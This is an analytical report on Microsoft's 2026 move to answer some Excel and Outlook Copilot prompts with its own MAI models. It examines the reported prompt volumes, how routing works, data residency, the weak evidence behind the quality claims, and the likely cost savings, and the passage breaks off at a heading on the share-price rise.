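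Suppose an average Excel task takes ten model calls. If Bloomberg's source counted users' requests, 50,000 prompts would mean 500,000 model calls. If the source counted model calls, 50,000 prompts would mean only 5,000 requests, and the shares estimated above would be ten times too high. Bloomberg's wording, "prompts … being completed", fits users' requests better, but an engineer reading a server log could easily have meant model calls.

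Cost depends on the number of tokens, which varies far more than the number of calls. A two-page email thread is under 900 tokens, so Copilot can summarise it using about 1,000 tokens in total. An Excel task with ten calls, each containing 20,000 tokens of workbook and instructions, uses 200,000. 50,000 email summaries would therefore use 50 million tokens, while 50,000 Excel tasks would use 10 billion.

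Bloomberg's story, as The Star carried it, gives no token count, so readers can't tell whether the prompts were mostly small tasks or large ones. Models also differ in how many tokens they use for similar work. Microsoft AI found that MAI-Code-1-Flash's median token use in GitHub Copilot was 10% lower than that of two comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Microsoft distinguishes between prompts when it measures cost. In a June 2026 test of Copilot Cowork, its staff sorted 12 prompts into light, medium and heavy, ran them 125 times in all, and calculated the cost of each run from the model, context, tools and running time.

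In the heaviest plausible mix, all 100,000 prompts would be 200,000-token Excel tasks, which would use 20 billion tokens a week, or about a trillion a year. Microsoft said in April that more than 300 customers were each on track to process over a trillion tokens that year on Foundry, its platform for companies that build their own AI software. At most, then, MAI's models would have processed about as many tokens in Excel and Outlook as one large Foundry customer, and any saving would have been small for Microsoft.

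### What could produce a volume this small?

The prompts could come from a trial in which Microsoft sends a random sample of ordinary traffic to its own model and compares the results. The sample would have to be well below 1% of traffic, because 1% of 150 million prompts is 1.5 million, fifteen times the top of the range. A trial limited to Excel fits more easily. If Excel receives about 12 million prompts a week, sending one in 200 to an MAI model would produce 60,000.

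Microsoft might instead have switched one or two narrow features entirely to its own models. For example, a button that suggests a formula would produce 50,000 prompts a week if 10,000 people each clicked it once every working day. "Starting to replace" would then be literally true of that feature, though hardly anyone would notice the change.

The figure would also fit the first days of a general rollout. Microsoft started MAI-Code-1-Flash with about a tenth of GitHub Copilot's individual users, but the first group of users in Excel and Outlook would have to be much smaller. At three prompts per seat each week, one customer with 50,000 seats would send 150,000 prompts in the two programs, more than Bloomberg's source reported for the MAI models across all customers. Microsoft's own employees could have produced the reported volume by testing the model before customers got it.

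Customers' reluctance to use an MAI model is a less likely explanation. According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella said in October that 90% of Copilot queries used Auto mode. If the share was anywhere near that in Excel and Outlook in July, Microsoft's software was choosing the model for most prompts and very rarely chose MAI. Microsoft therefore probably chose to keep the volume small, either out of caution or because the model was ready for only a few tasks.

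Bloomberg had one approximate number for a typical week, and it fits all of these explanations. The difference matters because Microsoft can end a trial without any customer noticing, while a rollout may reach millions of prompts within weeks. A count from a later week would have helped to tell them apart, since prompt volume tends to stay flat in a trial and grow in a rollout. A breakdown by feature or by customer would also have helped.

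## How does a Microsoft model come to answer an Excel prompt, and how well does it do?

On 23 July 2026, sixteen days after Bloomberg's story, Microsoft AI described the model it was running in Excel. Its engineers had further trained MAI-Code-1-Flash, the small coding model from June, on spreadsheet work. The company said the new model was as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the most common Excel tasks. It outlined the training but published almost nothing about how it had compared the two models.

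### From coding model to spreadsheet model

Microsoft AI first trained MAI-Code-1-Flash to code inside the GitHub Copilot harness. It then trained a checkpoint of that model with reinforcement learning in an Excel environment. An environment is a practice version of a job, with tasks, tools for doing them and a way to score the results.

Microsoft calls this approach "hill-climbing". In computer science, that means making a small change and keeping it if the score goes up. Microsoft AI uses the term for its whole development process, in which it designs the parts to work together.

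Microsoft AI's post does not describe a single training task, so the example here is only an illustration. Suppose the model has to build a summary table from a sheet of 2,000 sales, with a total for each region in each month. One attempt might go like this:

1. The model asks the harness for the column headings and a few sample rows.
2. The harness returns them, and the model finds columns for region, date and amount.
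3. The model writes a formula for each cell of the summary table, which adds up the amounts for one region and one month.
4. The harness enters the formulas, recalculates the sheet and returns the results. One column shows errors because some of the dates are text.
5. The model converts those dates, checks the table again and stops.

A checking program then scores the finished workbook. Say it gives half a point for correct totals and half a point if the totals update when someone changes a sale. Three attempts at the task might score as follows:

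| Attempt | What the model did | Score | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote formulas that cover all 2,000 rows | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| B | Worked out the right totals and typed them in as plain numbers | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | Typed in totals that leave out the last 40 rows | 0 | −0.5 |

The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in attempt A more likely and those in attempt C less likely. Attempt B has the average score, so in this simple version it changes nothing. One round makes very little difference, so the model needs a great many tasks to improve. For a later coding model, Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* mentions hundreds of thousands of environments in GitHub Copilot. The July post has no such number for Excel.

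The scoring strongly affects what the model learns. If it checked only the totals, attempt B would get full marks, and the model could learn to type in numbers. Those numbers would be out of date as soon as somebody edited the data, and a user might not notice for weeks.

A coding model is a sensible starting point because an Excel formula is a short piece of code. It has strict syntax and refers to cells by address, much as a program refers to variables by name, and one wrong reference can spoil the result. As in programming, working on a spreadsheet involves reading what is there, making a change, running it and fixing any errors. A model that has learned to do this with software therefore has less to learn about spreadsheets.

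Other parts of spreadsheet work have little to do with code. A request to "tidy this up" could mean removing duplicate rows or just making the columns wider. Software projects often come with automated tests, while the only check on a household budget or a sales forecast may be the person who asked for it.

Microsoft AI described Excel as a test of whether coding ability would carry over to office work. The good result it reported is consistent with that idea, but the model had trained on both coding and Excel tasks. Microsoft would have to give the same Excel training to a similar model without the coding stage to measure how much the coding helped, and the post describes no such comparison.

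Nadella did not distinguish between the two models on the July earnings call, when he named MAI-Code-1-Flash itself as the model used in Excel (Microsoft's transcript). On the same day, Suleyman (2026) confirmed in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that the Excel model had received the extra training.

### How Copilot picks a model

The Excel model answers a prompt only if Copilot's software sends it one. Microsoft has described the main parts of that process in public, though the order given here is partly an inference:

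1. The user types a request in Excel, with the model menu set to Auto or to a named model.
2. Copilot adds context, such as the relevant part of the workbook and sometimes material from the user's other files, meetings and chats.
3. Copilot's software rules out any supplier that the customer's administrator has blocked.
4. If the user has named a model, the request goes to that model. If the menu is on Auto, a router chooses.
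5. The chosen model does the task through the harness.

On the October earnings call, Nadella said that Auto "dynamically routes tasks across models, optimizing for quality, speed, and cost", according to Microsoft's transcript. He did not explain how the router weighs the three. A router can estimate how hard a request is before any model starts, for instance from its wording and the size of the workbook, but it will sometimes send a hard task to a weak model. It can also run a cheap model first and pass the task to a larger one if the result fails a check, which makes some users wait for two attempts.

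Microsoft has published a target for dividing tasks between models in one product, its security system MDASH. Suleyman wrote that a small MAI model was designed to handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept for the hardest 10%. Excel could work the same way, with routine formulas going to the MAI model and difficult analysis to GPT or Claude. But he gave no split for Excel, and if Bloomberg's figure is right, the MAI share in Excel was far below 90% in early July.

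Routing works only if Microsoft can swap one model for another. Nadella said in July that the company keeps the harness, context, memory and actions available to an agent separate from any one family of models, so that "every model is substitutable" (Microsoft). A model from any supplier can then use the same Excel tools. The MAI model may still have an advantage because its training included practice with spreadsheet tools, but Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had also worked together to optimise GPT-5.6 for the Office programs.

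The preferred outside model can change quickly. According to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*, GPT-5.6 replaced Claude in July as the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork, two months after Claude had become the default in several of them. In Berry's June account, Claude was only an option in Excel. If IDM is right and Excel was one of the programs where Claude had become the default, more of the prompts in Bloomberg's count may have come from Claude than Berry's account suggests.

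Nadella's October figure of 90% is the share of Copilot queries on Auto, the setting that lets Microsoft's software choose the model. Those queries can still go to GPT or Claude, so the figure doesn't show how often the software chose one of Microsoft's own models. It also covers Copilot as a whole, with no separate number for Excel. Auto has been the default since at least 2025, so the figure probably includes many people who have never opened the model menu.

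The meaning of "Auto" has also changed. In a roadmap entry from Microsoft (2025), it was one of three settings for a single model family, GPT-5, alongside "Quick response" and "Think deeper", and it controlled only how long the model should think. By October 2026 Auto selected the model as well, so Microsoft was now making that choice for customers who had left the menu unchanged for a year.

### What users and administrators can see

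Copilot's model menus differ between programs and changed several times in 2026. On 7 July, the day of Bloomberg's story, Menard (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed* that the named GPT models had disappeared from Copilot Chat. The remaining choices were Auto, Quick response, Think deeper and, for some users, Claude Opus. But Office Watch found that Excel's menu that month listed GPT and Claude models by name, alongside Auto.

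On 22 September Microsoft announced that it was adding Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to the choice of models. The next day, *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) showed a picture of the Excel menu and described Microsoft's own models as "coming soon", although Microsoft AI had said two months earlier that its model was live in Excel. Both statements can be true because Auto can use a model that is not on the menu, but users who wanted to try MAI had no obvious way to select it.

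Microsoft tells customers more about Anthropic's models than about its own. Its documentation describes on-screen indicators that Copilot is using Anthropic's models (Microsoft). Microsoft also keeps a public list of subprocessors, the outside companies and Microsoft affiliates that handle customer data on its behalf, and lets customers subscribe to notices of changes (Microsoft). Microsoft AI is a division of Microsoft, so a switch from GPT to MAI would presumably not appear on that list.

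Microsoft also does not ask customers to approve each new model. *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (tannerbriggs, 2025), a post on the company's blog, explains that Microsoft regularly changes the models behind Copilot and that customers do not need to adjust anything when it does.

Topedia Blog's *Granular access control for third-party AI model providers in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a setting that lets administrators allow or block an outside supplier for particular users or groups, up to 999 of them per supplier. The setting applies to all of that supplier's models, so an administrator cannot allow one Claude model and block another. It covers only third parties, so a company that blocked Anthropic would not have blocked MAI.

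### Where the data goes

To answer a prompt about a workbook, a model has to receive some of what is in it, which may include salaries or unpublished results. Microsoft's overview of AI models in its online services sorts them by who runs them:

- Microsoft hosts and operates some models itself, including OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud. In these cases, according to the overview, "data does not leave Microsoft".
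- A subprocessor runs its own model but handles the data under Microsoft's data protection terms, and may use it only for the service Microsoft has engaged it to provide. Anthropic is one.
- An independent processor handles the data under its own terms, outside Microsoft's safeguards. Microsoft closed this route for Anthropic's models on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft).

The overview does not mention MAI, but Microsoft built and runs these models, so they fit the description of models it hosts and operates itself. An Excel prompt sent to MAI should therefore stay inside Microsoft.

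Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in June that with Claude, by contrast, the data travels from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mostly in the United States. The analysts thought that Anthropic's status as a subprocessor might not be enough for some companies.

According to Quartz, Microsoft uses GPT-5.6 both natively and through OpenAI's API, the service OpenAI uses to sell access to its models. The promise that data stays with Microsoft covers models hosted on Azure, but it doesn't specify what happens to prompts sent through OpenAI's API.

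After 9 December, data residency will be a weaker reason, if it ever was one, to send European prompts to MAI instead of Claude. Lamanna's *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) announced on 5 November that Microsoft would bring Claude in Copilot inside the boundary. Microsoft plans to switch Claude on by default on 9 December unless an administrator has disabled the setting, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026) reports that UK users get the same default that day.

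### Is the Excel model as good as GPT-5.6?

Microsoft AI based its claim on "user feedback from production traffic", meaning feedback from people using the live product. In one respect this is better evidence than a benchmark, because real users made the requests. But the company published no sample size, margin of error or list of the "most common tasks". It also did not define feedback, which could mean thumbs-up clicks, survey answers or how often users kept the model's changes.

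We don't know which version of GPT-5.6 Microsoft's model matched. There are three: Sol, the flagship; Terra, for businesses; and Luna, a cheap, fast model for high-volume work. Office Watch complained in July that Microsoft did not tell Copilot users which one they were getting. Matching Luna would be a much smaller achievement than matching Sol.

GPT-5.6 also launched in Copilot only on 9 July, and Microsoft AI published its claim on 23 July, so the comparison can include at most 14 days of feedback on GPT-5.6 from ordinary Copilot users.

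#### How many ratings would be enough?

Suppose the MAI model answered 50,000 Excel prompts a week and users rated one answer in every 200. Two weeks would produce 500 ratings. If 80% of them were favourable, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.035

The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the true approval rate could plausibly be from 76.5% to 83.5%. If GPT-5.6 also had 500 ratings, the margin on the difference between the two models would be about 5 points. Both could score 80% in the sample even if GPT-5.6's true approval rate were 4 points higher.

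Microsoft may have had far more data than this. If "feedback" means whether users kept or undid the model's changes, almost every prompt produces a result, and 100,000 results would cut the margin of error for one model to about a quarter of a percentage point. With that much data, a tie would be unlikely to be due to chance. "On par" could therefore mean that Microsoft measured the models precisely and found them about equal, or that it had too little data to detect a difference. Readers can't tell which from the post.

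#### Did both models get the same work?

A huge sample would not help if the router sent the easier prompts to the smaller model. This example uses invented numbers:

| | MAI model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts, as a share of its work | 90% | 70% |
| Approval on easy prompts | 85% | 90% |
| Approval on hard prompts | 45% | 60% |
| Overall approval | 81% | 81% |

The MAI model does worse on easy prompts and much worse on hard ones, but the overall scores are equal because it gets fewer hard prompts. Limiting the comparison to common tasks would reduce this effect but might not remove it, because prompts for the same task can differ in difficulty. For example, "Build a summary table" is harder when the sheet has six years of records in three date formats than when it has 50 clean rows.

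The best remedy is to assign prompts at random, so that both models get the same mix of work. Microsoft could do this easily in a product where its own software chooses the model. The post does not mention whether Microsoft did.

#### Are common tasks too easy?

At Build in June, Microsoft compared its Excel model with GPT-5.4. Seven weeks later it claimed to match GPT-5.6. The MAI model may have improved as fast as OpenAI's did. Or all of these models may do well on routine requests, in which case a test of such requests would likely produce a tie even if one model were better at harder work.

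Nadella's remarks in October fit this second explanation. He said Microsoft generally aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release (Microsoft). The company claimed to have matched GPT-5.6 in Excel after two weeks, which is easier to believe if the comparison left out the hard tasks. Quartz reported that GPT-5.6 was meant to help with more complex analysis in Excel, so its advantage may lie mostly in work the claim does not cover.

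Users can also approve of a wrong answer. A neat table with a formula that stops one row too early looks the same as a correct one, so the user may click thumbs-up and find the mistake at the end of the quarter, or never. Feedback is useful for catching answers that are slow, ugly or obviously broken, but serious spreadsheet errors often go unnoticed.

Even so, Microsoft's narrow claim is believable, because a small model with special training can plausibly match a large general one on a limited set of routine tasks. Microsoft had good reason to restrict its claim to those tasks. The published evidence is too thin to show that its model matched a larger one on them, and it does not support the broader idea that the MAI model could replace GPT-5.6 throughout Excel.

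### The GitHub Copilot results

Microsoft AI was more specific about the original coding model. It compared MAI-Code-1-Flash with two other small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported these results from GitHub Copilot:

| Measure | MAI-Code-1-Flash's result |
|---|---|
| Code acceptance in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor | About 10% higher than either model |
| Median token use | 10% lower than either model |
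| Developers returning on several days | 6% more likely than with GPT-5.4 Mini, 11% more likely than with Haiku 4.5 |

The acceptance rate is the most useful of these because a developer who accepts code has usually at least glanced at it. But "10% higher" is ambiguous, and Microsoft AI did not give the underlying rates. If developers accepted 30% of another model's suggestions, a 10% relative increase would raise the rate to 33%, while an increase of 10 percentage points would raise it to 40%.

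The token figure is a median, so a handful of very long tasks would hardly affect it, even though they could account for much of the total. Microsoft AI also reported more "user-initiated turns" with its model. Developers may have sent more messages because they liked working with it, or because the first answer was not right. If the 10% reduction is per turn, a developer who needs 12% more turns would use slightly more tokens overall (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008).

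Routing could affect these numbers as well. GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026) announced in June that users on the Free and Student plans would get only automatic model selection. If the router gave MAI-Code-1-Flash simpler jobs than the other two models, developers would probably accept more of its code for that reason alone. The numbers do not separate these users from developers who chose the model themselves.

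None of this measures spreadsheet work. The GitHub results make it more likely that the Excel model started from a capable base, but they compare Microsoft's model only with small models. In Excel, Microsoft claimed to match a family of models that includes OpenAI's flagship.

### What would an independent test need?

The comparison with GPT-5.6 in Microsoft AI's post relies entirely on the company's own data. It was hard for outside testers to be sure they had reached the right model while Excel's menu did not list it. They could test MAI-Code-1-Flash through GitHub Copilot instead, but that version has not had the Excel training and runs in a different harness.

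If a tester had access to the Excel model by name, the test would be fairly simple. The tester would give it and each of the three GPT-5.6 models the same workbooks and requests several times, then check the finished sheets cell by cell. The requests would need to include hard tasks as well as common ones. Some checks should change the source data afterwards, to catch a model that has typed in the right totals as plain numbers instead of using formulas.

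## How much could Microsoft save by answering prompts with its own models?

At the volume Bloomberg reported in July 2026, Microsoft was probably saving between a few hundred dollars and tens of thousands of dollars a week. If its models took over most Excel and Outlook prompts, the saving could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The amount depends heavily on whose models they replace, because Microsoft pays Anthropic to use its models but seems to pay little more than computing costs for OpenAI's.

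### Why the cost of a prompt matters

Many Copilot customers get 20% to 40% off the list price of $30 per seat a month, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), so they pay $18 to $24. The fee doesn't change with use, so each extra prompt adds cost but no revenue, though heavy use may persuade a customer to renew.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on the July 2026 earnings call that gross margin had already slipped slightly in the division that includes Office as people used Copilot more (Microsoft's transcript). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a product.

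Microsoft has begun to charge for some use on top of the seat price, adding usage-based billing to GitHub Copilot in June 2026 and to Copilot Cowork in July. When Microsoft bills for an extra prompt, a cheaper model either raises its profit on that prompt or lets it lower the price. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, reports that the number of Copilot customers using paid credits rose by more than 75% in the following quarter. But the July charges were for Cowork, and the seat price still covered ordinary Excel and Outlook prompts.

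### What Microsoft pays Anthropic

Suleyman's remark about Anthropic's cost was partly a sales pitch. He made it in an interview with Bloomberg during the week of Build, when he was promoting the MAI models to businesses as a cheaper choice. He said that "Anthropic is extremely expensive" and that many people were "urgently looking for alternatives", then said he wanted to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" Microsoft's own bill.

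He was also talking about more than Copilot. In the same interview, he said that many people inside Microsoft were "spending millions of dollars" on AI tokens, The Next Web reported. Around that time, Microsoft told staff in some divisions that it would cut off their access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, partly because of token costs, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*. Moving Excel prompts to an MAI model would not reduce that internal spending.

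Microsoft has not published what it pays Anthropic. In January 2026 The Information reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that Microsoft had recently been on pace to spend nearly $500 million a year on Anthropic's AI for its products. By October Microsoft was on track to pay more than $2 billion a year for Claude in Copilot, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that summarises an article The Information published that month, *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*.

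The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), instead describes the $2 billion as the amount the executive Charles Lamanna urged Microsoft in 2025 to spend each year. Parekh's reading fits better with the $500 million reported in January. If Parekh is right, the bill roughly quadrupled in the months around Suleyman's promise to eliminate it.

When Microsoft and Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2025, Anthropic said Microsoft had committed to continuing access to Claude across its Copilot products. Microsoft could honour that commitment and still reduce its bill for Claude by keeping the model available but having Auto mode choose it less often. The bill would disappear only if customers also stopped choosing Claude.

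### Does Microsoft pay OpenAI for each prompt?

Microsoft's executives say the company pays no licence fee for OpenAI's models. On the April 2026 call, Hood described the intellectual property from Microsoft's partnerships as "obviously free to us for a long time". Nadella called OpenAI's leading model "royalty free" through 2032 (Microsoft's transcript). Parekh and 爱范儿 report that Microsoft can run OpenAI's models for free.

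Bloomberg's story, as carried by The Star, instead describes the arrangement as a temporary discount, and SiliconANGLE wrote that the discounted costs "still add up". This may be compatible with royalty-free access, because even a royalty-free model takes chips and electricity to run. Microsoft also gets some of its GPT-5.6 answers through OpenAI's API, according to Quartz. OpenAI normally charges for the API by use, but nobody has published what Microsoft pays for it. Microsoft probably pays only the computing cost of most GPT prompts and may also pay a fee for some.

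That makes replacing Claude worth much more than replacing GPT. The costs in this example are invented:

| Model that would have answered | Cost of its answer | Cost of MAI's answer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 cents, mostly Anthropic's fee | 1 cent | 9 cents |
| GPT, run by Microsoft | 3 cents of computing | 1 cent | 2 cents |

In this example, Microsoft could save 7 of the 9 cents on a Claude prompt by sending it to GPT instead. It seems to have done this on a large scale. Parekh writes that as OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's during 2026, Lamanna had Copilot use OpenAI's models more for Agent Mode because Microsoft could run them for free. Where GPT does the job equally well, using the MAI model saves only 2 cents more.

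However, a "free" GPT model still occupies chips that Microsoft could rent to someone else. Hood said in April that she expected capacity to remain short at least through 2026, and in July that Microsoft had been selling freed capacity to cloud customers within the same quarter. While that shortage lasts, the cost of a GPT answer includes the rent Microsoft gives up. A smaller model could therefore be worth more to Microsoft than the electricity it saves.

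### The saving at different volumes

The calculation is simple:

**saving = prompts × (outside cost per prompt − own cost per prompt) − cost of building and maintaining the model**

Suppose that the gap between the outside cost and Microsoft's own is 5 cents a prompt. Before subtracting anything for the model itself, the saving would be:

| Prompts a week | Saving a week | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|
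| 100,000, the top of Bloomberg's range | $5,000 | $260,000 |
| 90 million, a rough estimate for all of Excel and Outlook | $4.5 million | $234 million |
| 1 billion | $50 million | $2.6 billion |

At the July volume, Microsoft would save $260,000 a year, which might pay for one experienced engineer. It expected its cost of goods sold to be nearly $30 billion in the following quarter alone. Cutting costs can explain why Microsoft wanted its own models in Excel and Outlook, but it was saving very little on the prompts it had moved by July.

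The 5-cent gap is a guess, and public prices show how much it could vary. SiliconANGLE listed GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $30 per million output tokens, which it writes. MAI-Thinking-1 starts at $2 and $8, according to IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI models explained*. DeepSeek charges 43.5 and 87 cents for its V4-Pro model. The table applies those prices to a short email summary with 900 input tokens and 100 output tokens, and to a long Excel task with 190,000 and 10,000.

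| | Email summary | Long Excel task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75 cents | $1.25 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 0.26 cents | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.05 cents | $0.09 |

MAI-Thinking-1 costs about half a cent less than GPT-5.5 for the email and 79 cents less for the Excel task. Moving 100,000 email summaries a week would save about $490 a week. Moving 100,000 long Excel tasks a week would save about $79,000 a week, or $4.1 million a year, which is about 0.2% of the $2 billion that Microsoft was reportedly on track to pay Anthropic.

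These prices are for outside customers and include the supplier's profit. Microsoft does not pay OpenAI's list price, and the model it trained for Excel is much smaller than MAI-Thinking-1. Suppliers also commonly charge less for input that repeats across calls, which would lower the Excel figures considerably. The table is therefore more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating Microsoft's costs. A long Excel task costs over 150 times as much as an email summary, so the mix of prompts matters as much as their number.

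### Why the MAI model is cheaper to run

Microsoft AI says its Excel model costs less because it has fewer parameters, uses fewer tokens, and runs on older chips.

The Excel model is built on MAI-Code-1-Flash and has its 5 billion active parameters, so it needs little computation per token. Microsoft says the model matched GPT-5.6, but OpenAI does not publish GPT-5.6's size, so outsiders can't work out how much less computation the Excel model needs.

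Fewer tokens mean less computing for the same job. The Stack reported in June that MAI-Code-1-Flash needed up to 60% fewer tokens than the Claude models in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft AI later reported a reduction of only 10% from live use, but that was compared with other small models.

The two effects multiply, so a model that uses half as many tokens at a fifth of the cost per token does the job for a tenth of the price. Microsoft AI made a similar claim at Build, calling its Excel model "up to 10X more efficient" than GPT-5.4. In July it said only that the model was "more cost-efficient" than GPT-5.6, and Nadella spoke of "significantly lower cost", but neither gave a percentage.

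Making Microsoft's own models cheaper to run also has diminishing returns. If a model costs a tenth as much as the outside one, each prompt moved to it saves 90% of the outside cost. Making the model ten times cheaper again would save only another 9%. From there, Microsoft would save far more by moving more prompts.

#### Older chips

Microsoft AI says the Excel model can run on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which date from 2020 and 2022, rather than the latest generation. A small model can do this partly because it needs less memory, and both chips commonly have only 80 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of MAI-Code-1-Flash, which has 137 billion parameters, takes up 137 gigabytes and fits on two chips. MAI-Thinking-1, which has about a trillion parameters, would need 13 chips to hold its parameters, not counting the memory needed for prompts.

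Microsoft has already paid for the older chips in its data centres, and using them for Excel frees newer ones for cloud customers or training. How much that saves depends on what the older chips would otherwise be doing. If they would be idle, the extra cost is mostly electricity. If a customer would rent them, Microsoft loses the rent, which is probably lower than for the newest chips. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work, which offsets part of the saving.

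Microsoft's Maia 200 chip could lower costs further. Nadella said in July that it delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in Microsoft's data centres. But the chip runs OpenAI's models and MAI's, so it reduces the cost of both.

### Do the savings in Dynamics 365 and PowerPoint carry over?

Microsoft has published percentage savings for two other products. On the July call, Nadella said an MAI voice model had cut GPU costs (the cost of AI chips) by 89% in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and customer service. He said an MAI image model had cut them by up to 84% in PowerPoint. In a post the same day, Suleyman wrote that MAI models were in many cases saving 50% to 90% of GPU costs.

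Those numbers don't apply to Excel, because generating a picture or a voice takes different models and different computing from working through a spreadsheet. A long Excel task may send much of the workbook through the model again at every step, and we can't estimate that cost from a cheaper image model.

Suleyman measured the PowerPoint saving against GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI image model, but did not identify what the voice model had replaced. He wrote "up to" 89% for voice, where Nadella had said 89%. "Up to" describes the best case. For example, if one image in ten saved 84% and the rest saved 40%, the average saving would be about 44%.

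Suleyman's post lists Excel alongside these products but gives no percentage for it. Microsoft may not have wanted to reveal what it was paying, or the Excel saving may have been less impressive.

### What could shrink the saving?

#### Training

Microsoft has to pay for a model before it answers a single prompt. IntuitionLabs reports that MAI-Thinking-1 learned from 30 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

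6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $11 million. That figure excludes staff, data, failed experiments and all later training, which together probably cost far more.

If Microsoft saved 5 cents a prompt, it would need 220 million prompts to recover the $11 million. That would take 42 years at 100,000 prompts a week, or less than three weeks if the model answered every Excel and Outlook prompt.

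The savings from Excel do not have to cover all of this cost, because GitHub Copilot uses the same family of models and Microsoft also sells access to MAI models. Once the base model exists, its cost is sunk, so the decision about Excel depends only on the cost of the extra training and upkeep. But upkeep is ongoing, because rivals release better models every few months and Microsoft has to retrain its own to keep them comparable.

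Microsoft also counts fees and computing for Copilot's answers as cost of goods sold, but counts training and other development of new models mostly as research and development. Replacing Claude with an MAI model could therefore raise the gross margin without reducing Microsoft's total spending. Hood said in July that operating expenses had grown 10%, driven by computing capacity, talent and data for research and development.

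#### Poor answers

If the MAI model gives weaker answers, a concern The Decoder raised, the effect on Microsoft's savings depends on who bears the cost of a bad answer.

Suppose an MAI answer costs 1 cent and an outside answer costs 6 cents, which gives the 5-cent gap. If the MAI answer fails, the user tries again and the outside model answers, so Microsoft pays 7 cents instead of 6. Microsoft would still save money overall as long as fewer than five in six MAI answers failed.

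The customer's position is much worse. An employee who costs $40 an hour costs about 67 cents a minute. If each failure wastes one minute, customers lose more than Microsoft saves once about 7% of the answers fail. Under a flat seat price, Microsoft keeps the whole saving and the customer pays for the wasted time, so a model could benefit Microsoft while leaving its customers worse off. Microsoft would eventually lose revenue if those customers cancelled their seats. A wrong answer that nobody notices could do a customer far more harm than a wasted minute.

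#### Cheaper alternatives

The saving also shrinks when the outside model gets cheaper. If OpenAI halved the list price of GPT-5.5, the saving on the long Excel task would fall from 79 cents to about 17. DeepSeek's price is already below MAI-Thinking-1's, though some American companies worry about the security of Chinese models.

For models that Microsoft runs itself, better engineering has the same effect. Nadella said in July that Microsoft had quadrupled its Copilot throughput, the amount of work the same equipment can do, since the start of the year. AlphaSense reports a further rise of more than 50% in the next quarter. If GPT's computing cost fell from 3 cents to 0.75 and MAI's from 1 cent to 0.25, the gap would shrink from 2 cents to half a cent, and Microsoft would have less reason to switch from GPT to MAI.

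#### Bargaining power

The formula leaves out the lower prices Microsoft might negotiate because it has its own models, a benefit that doesn't depend on the number of prompts they answer. Bloomberg wrote that Suleyman's team wanted to ensure Microsoft wouldn't have to pay whatever the leading AI companies decided to charge. A credible replacement could help Microsoft negotiate with Anthropic now and with OpenAI before the licence ends in 2032. A 10% discount on a $2 billion bill would save $200 million a year. To save that much at 5 cents a prompt, Microsoft would have to move about 77 million prompts a week to its own models.

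## Did the report cause the 2% rise in Microsoft's shares?

Bloomberg's report may have added a little to the rise, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Investors were already moving money from chip makers into software companies that week, and several other software shares rose at least as much as Microsoft's on 7 July 2026. Minute-by-minute prices for Microsoft's shares around the time Bloomberg's story came out would settle the matter, but nobody has published them.

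### What the price did

Microsoft's shares closed at $390.49 on 2 July, the last session before a long holiday weekend. At 11:00 New York time on Monday 6 July, they were down $5.00, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). They ended the day down 0.96%, at about $386.74.

Microsoft's shares rose 1.75% on 7 July according to one account and about 2% according to others. The 2% may be 1.75% rounded up, or it may be a gain measured during the day's trading. A 1.75% rise from $386.74 gives a close of about $393.50, and a 2% rise gives about $394.50. This report has no confirmed closing price for 7 July, so the calculations below use both percentages.

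The time Bloomberg published its report is also uncertain. Stan's follow-up in The Next Web is time-stamped 18:34 on 7 July, without a time zone. If that is Universal Time, it was 14:34 in New York, and investors had at least 85 minutes to react before the market closed at 16:00. If it is Amsterdam time, they had over three hours. If it is New York time, the follow-up appeared after the close and does not show whether Bloomberg's story came out in time to affect the day's price.

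The Chinese newswire 财联社 published a flash, *微软开始在部分软件中改用自研AI模型 减少对OpenAI和Anthropic依赖* (2026), at 05:15 Beijing time on 8 July, or 17:15 in New York on 7 July. The US market had already closed by then, so the flash doesn't show whether Bloomberg's story came out before the shares rose. Bloomberg probably published the story during trading hours, but it is unknown how much of the day's rise came before it.

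### Separating the news from the market

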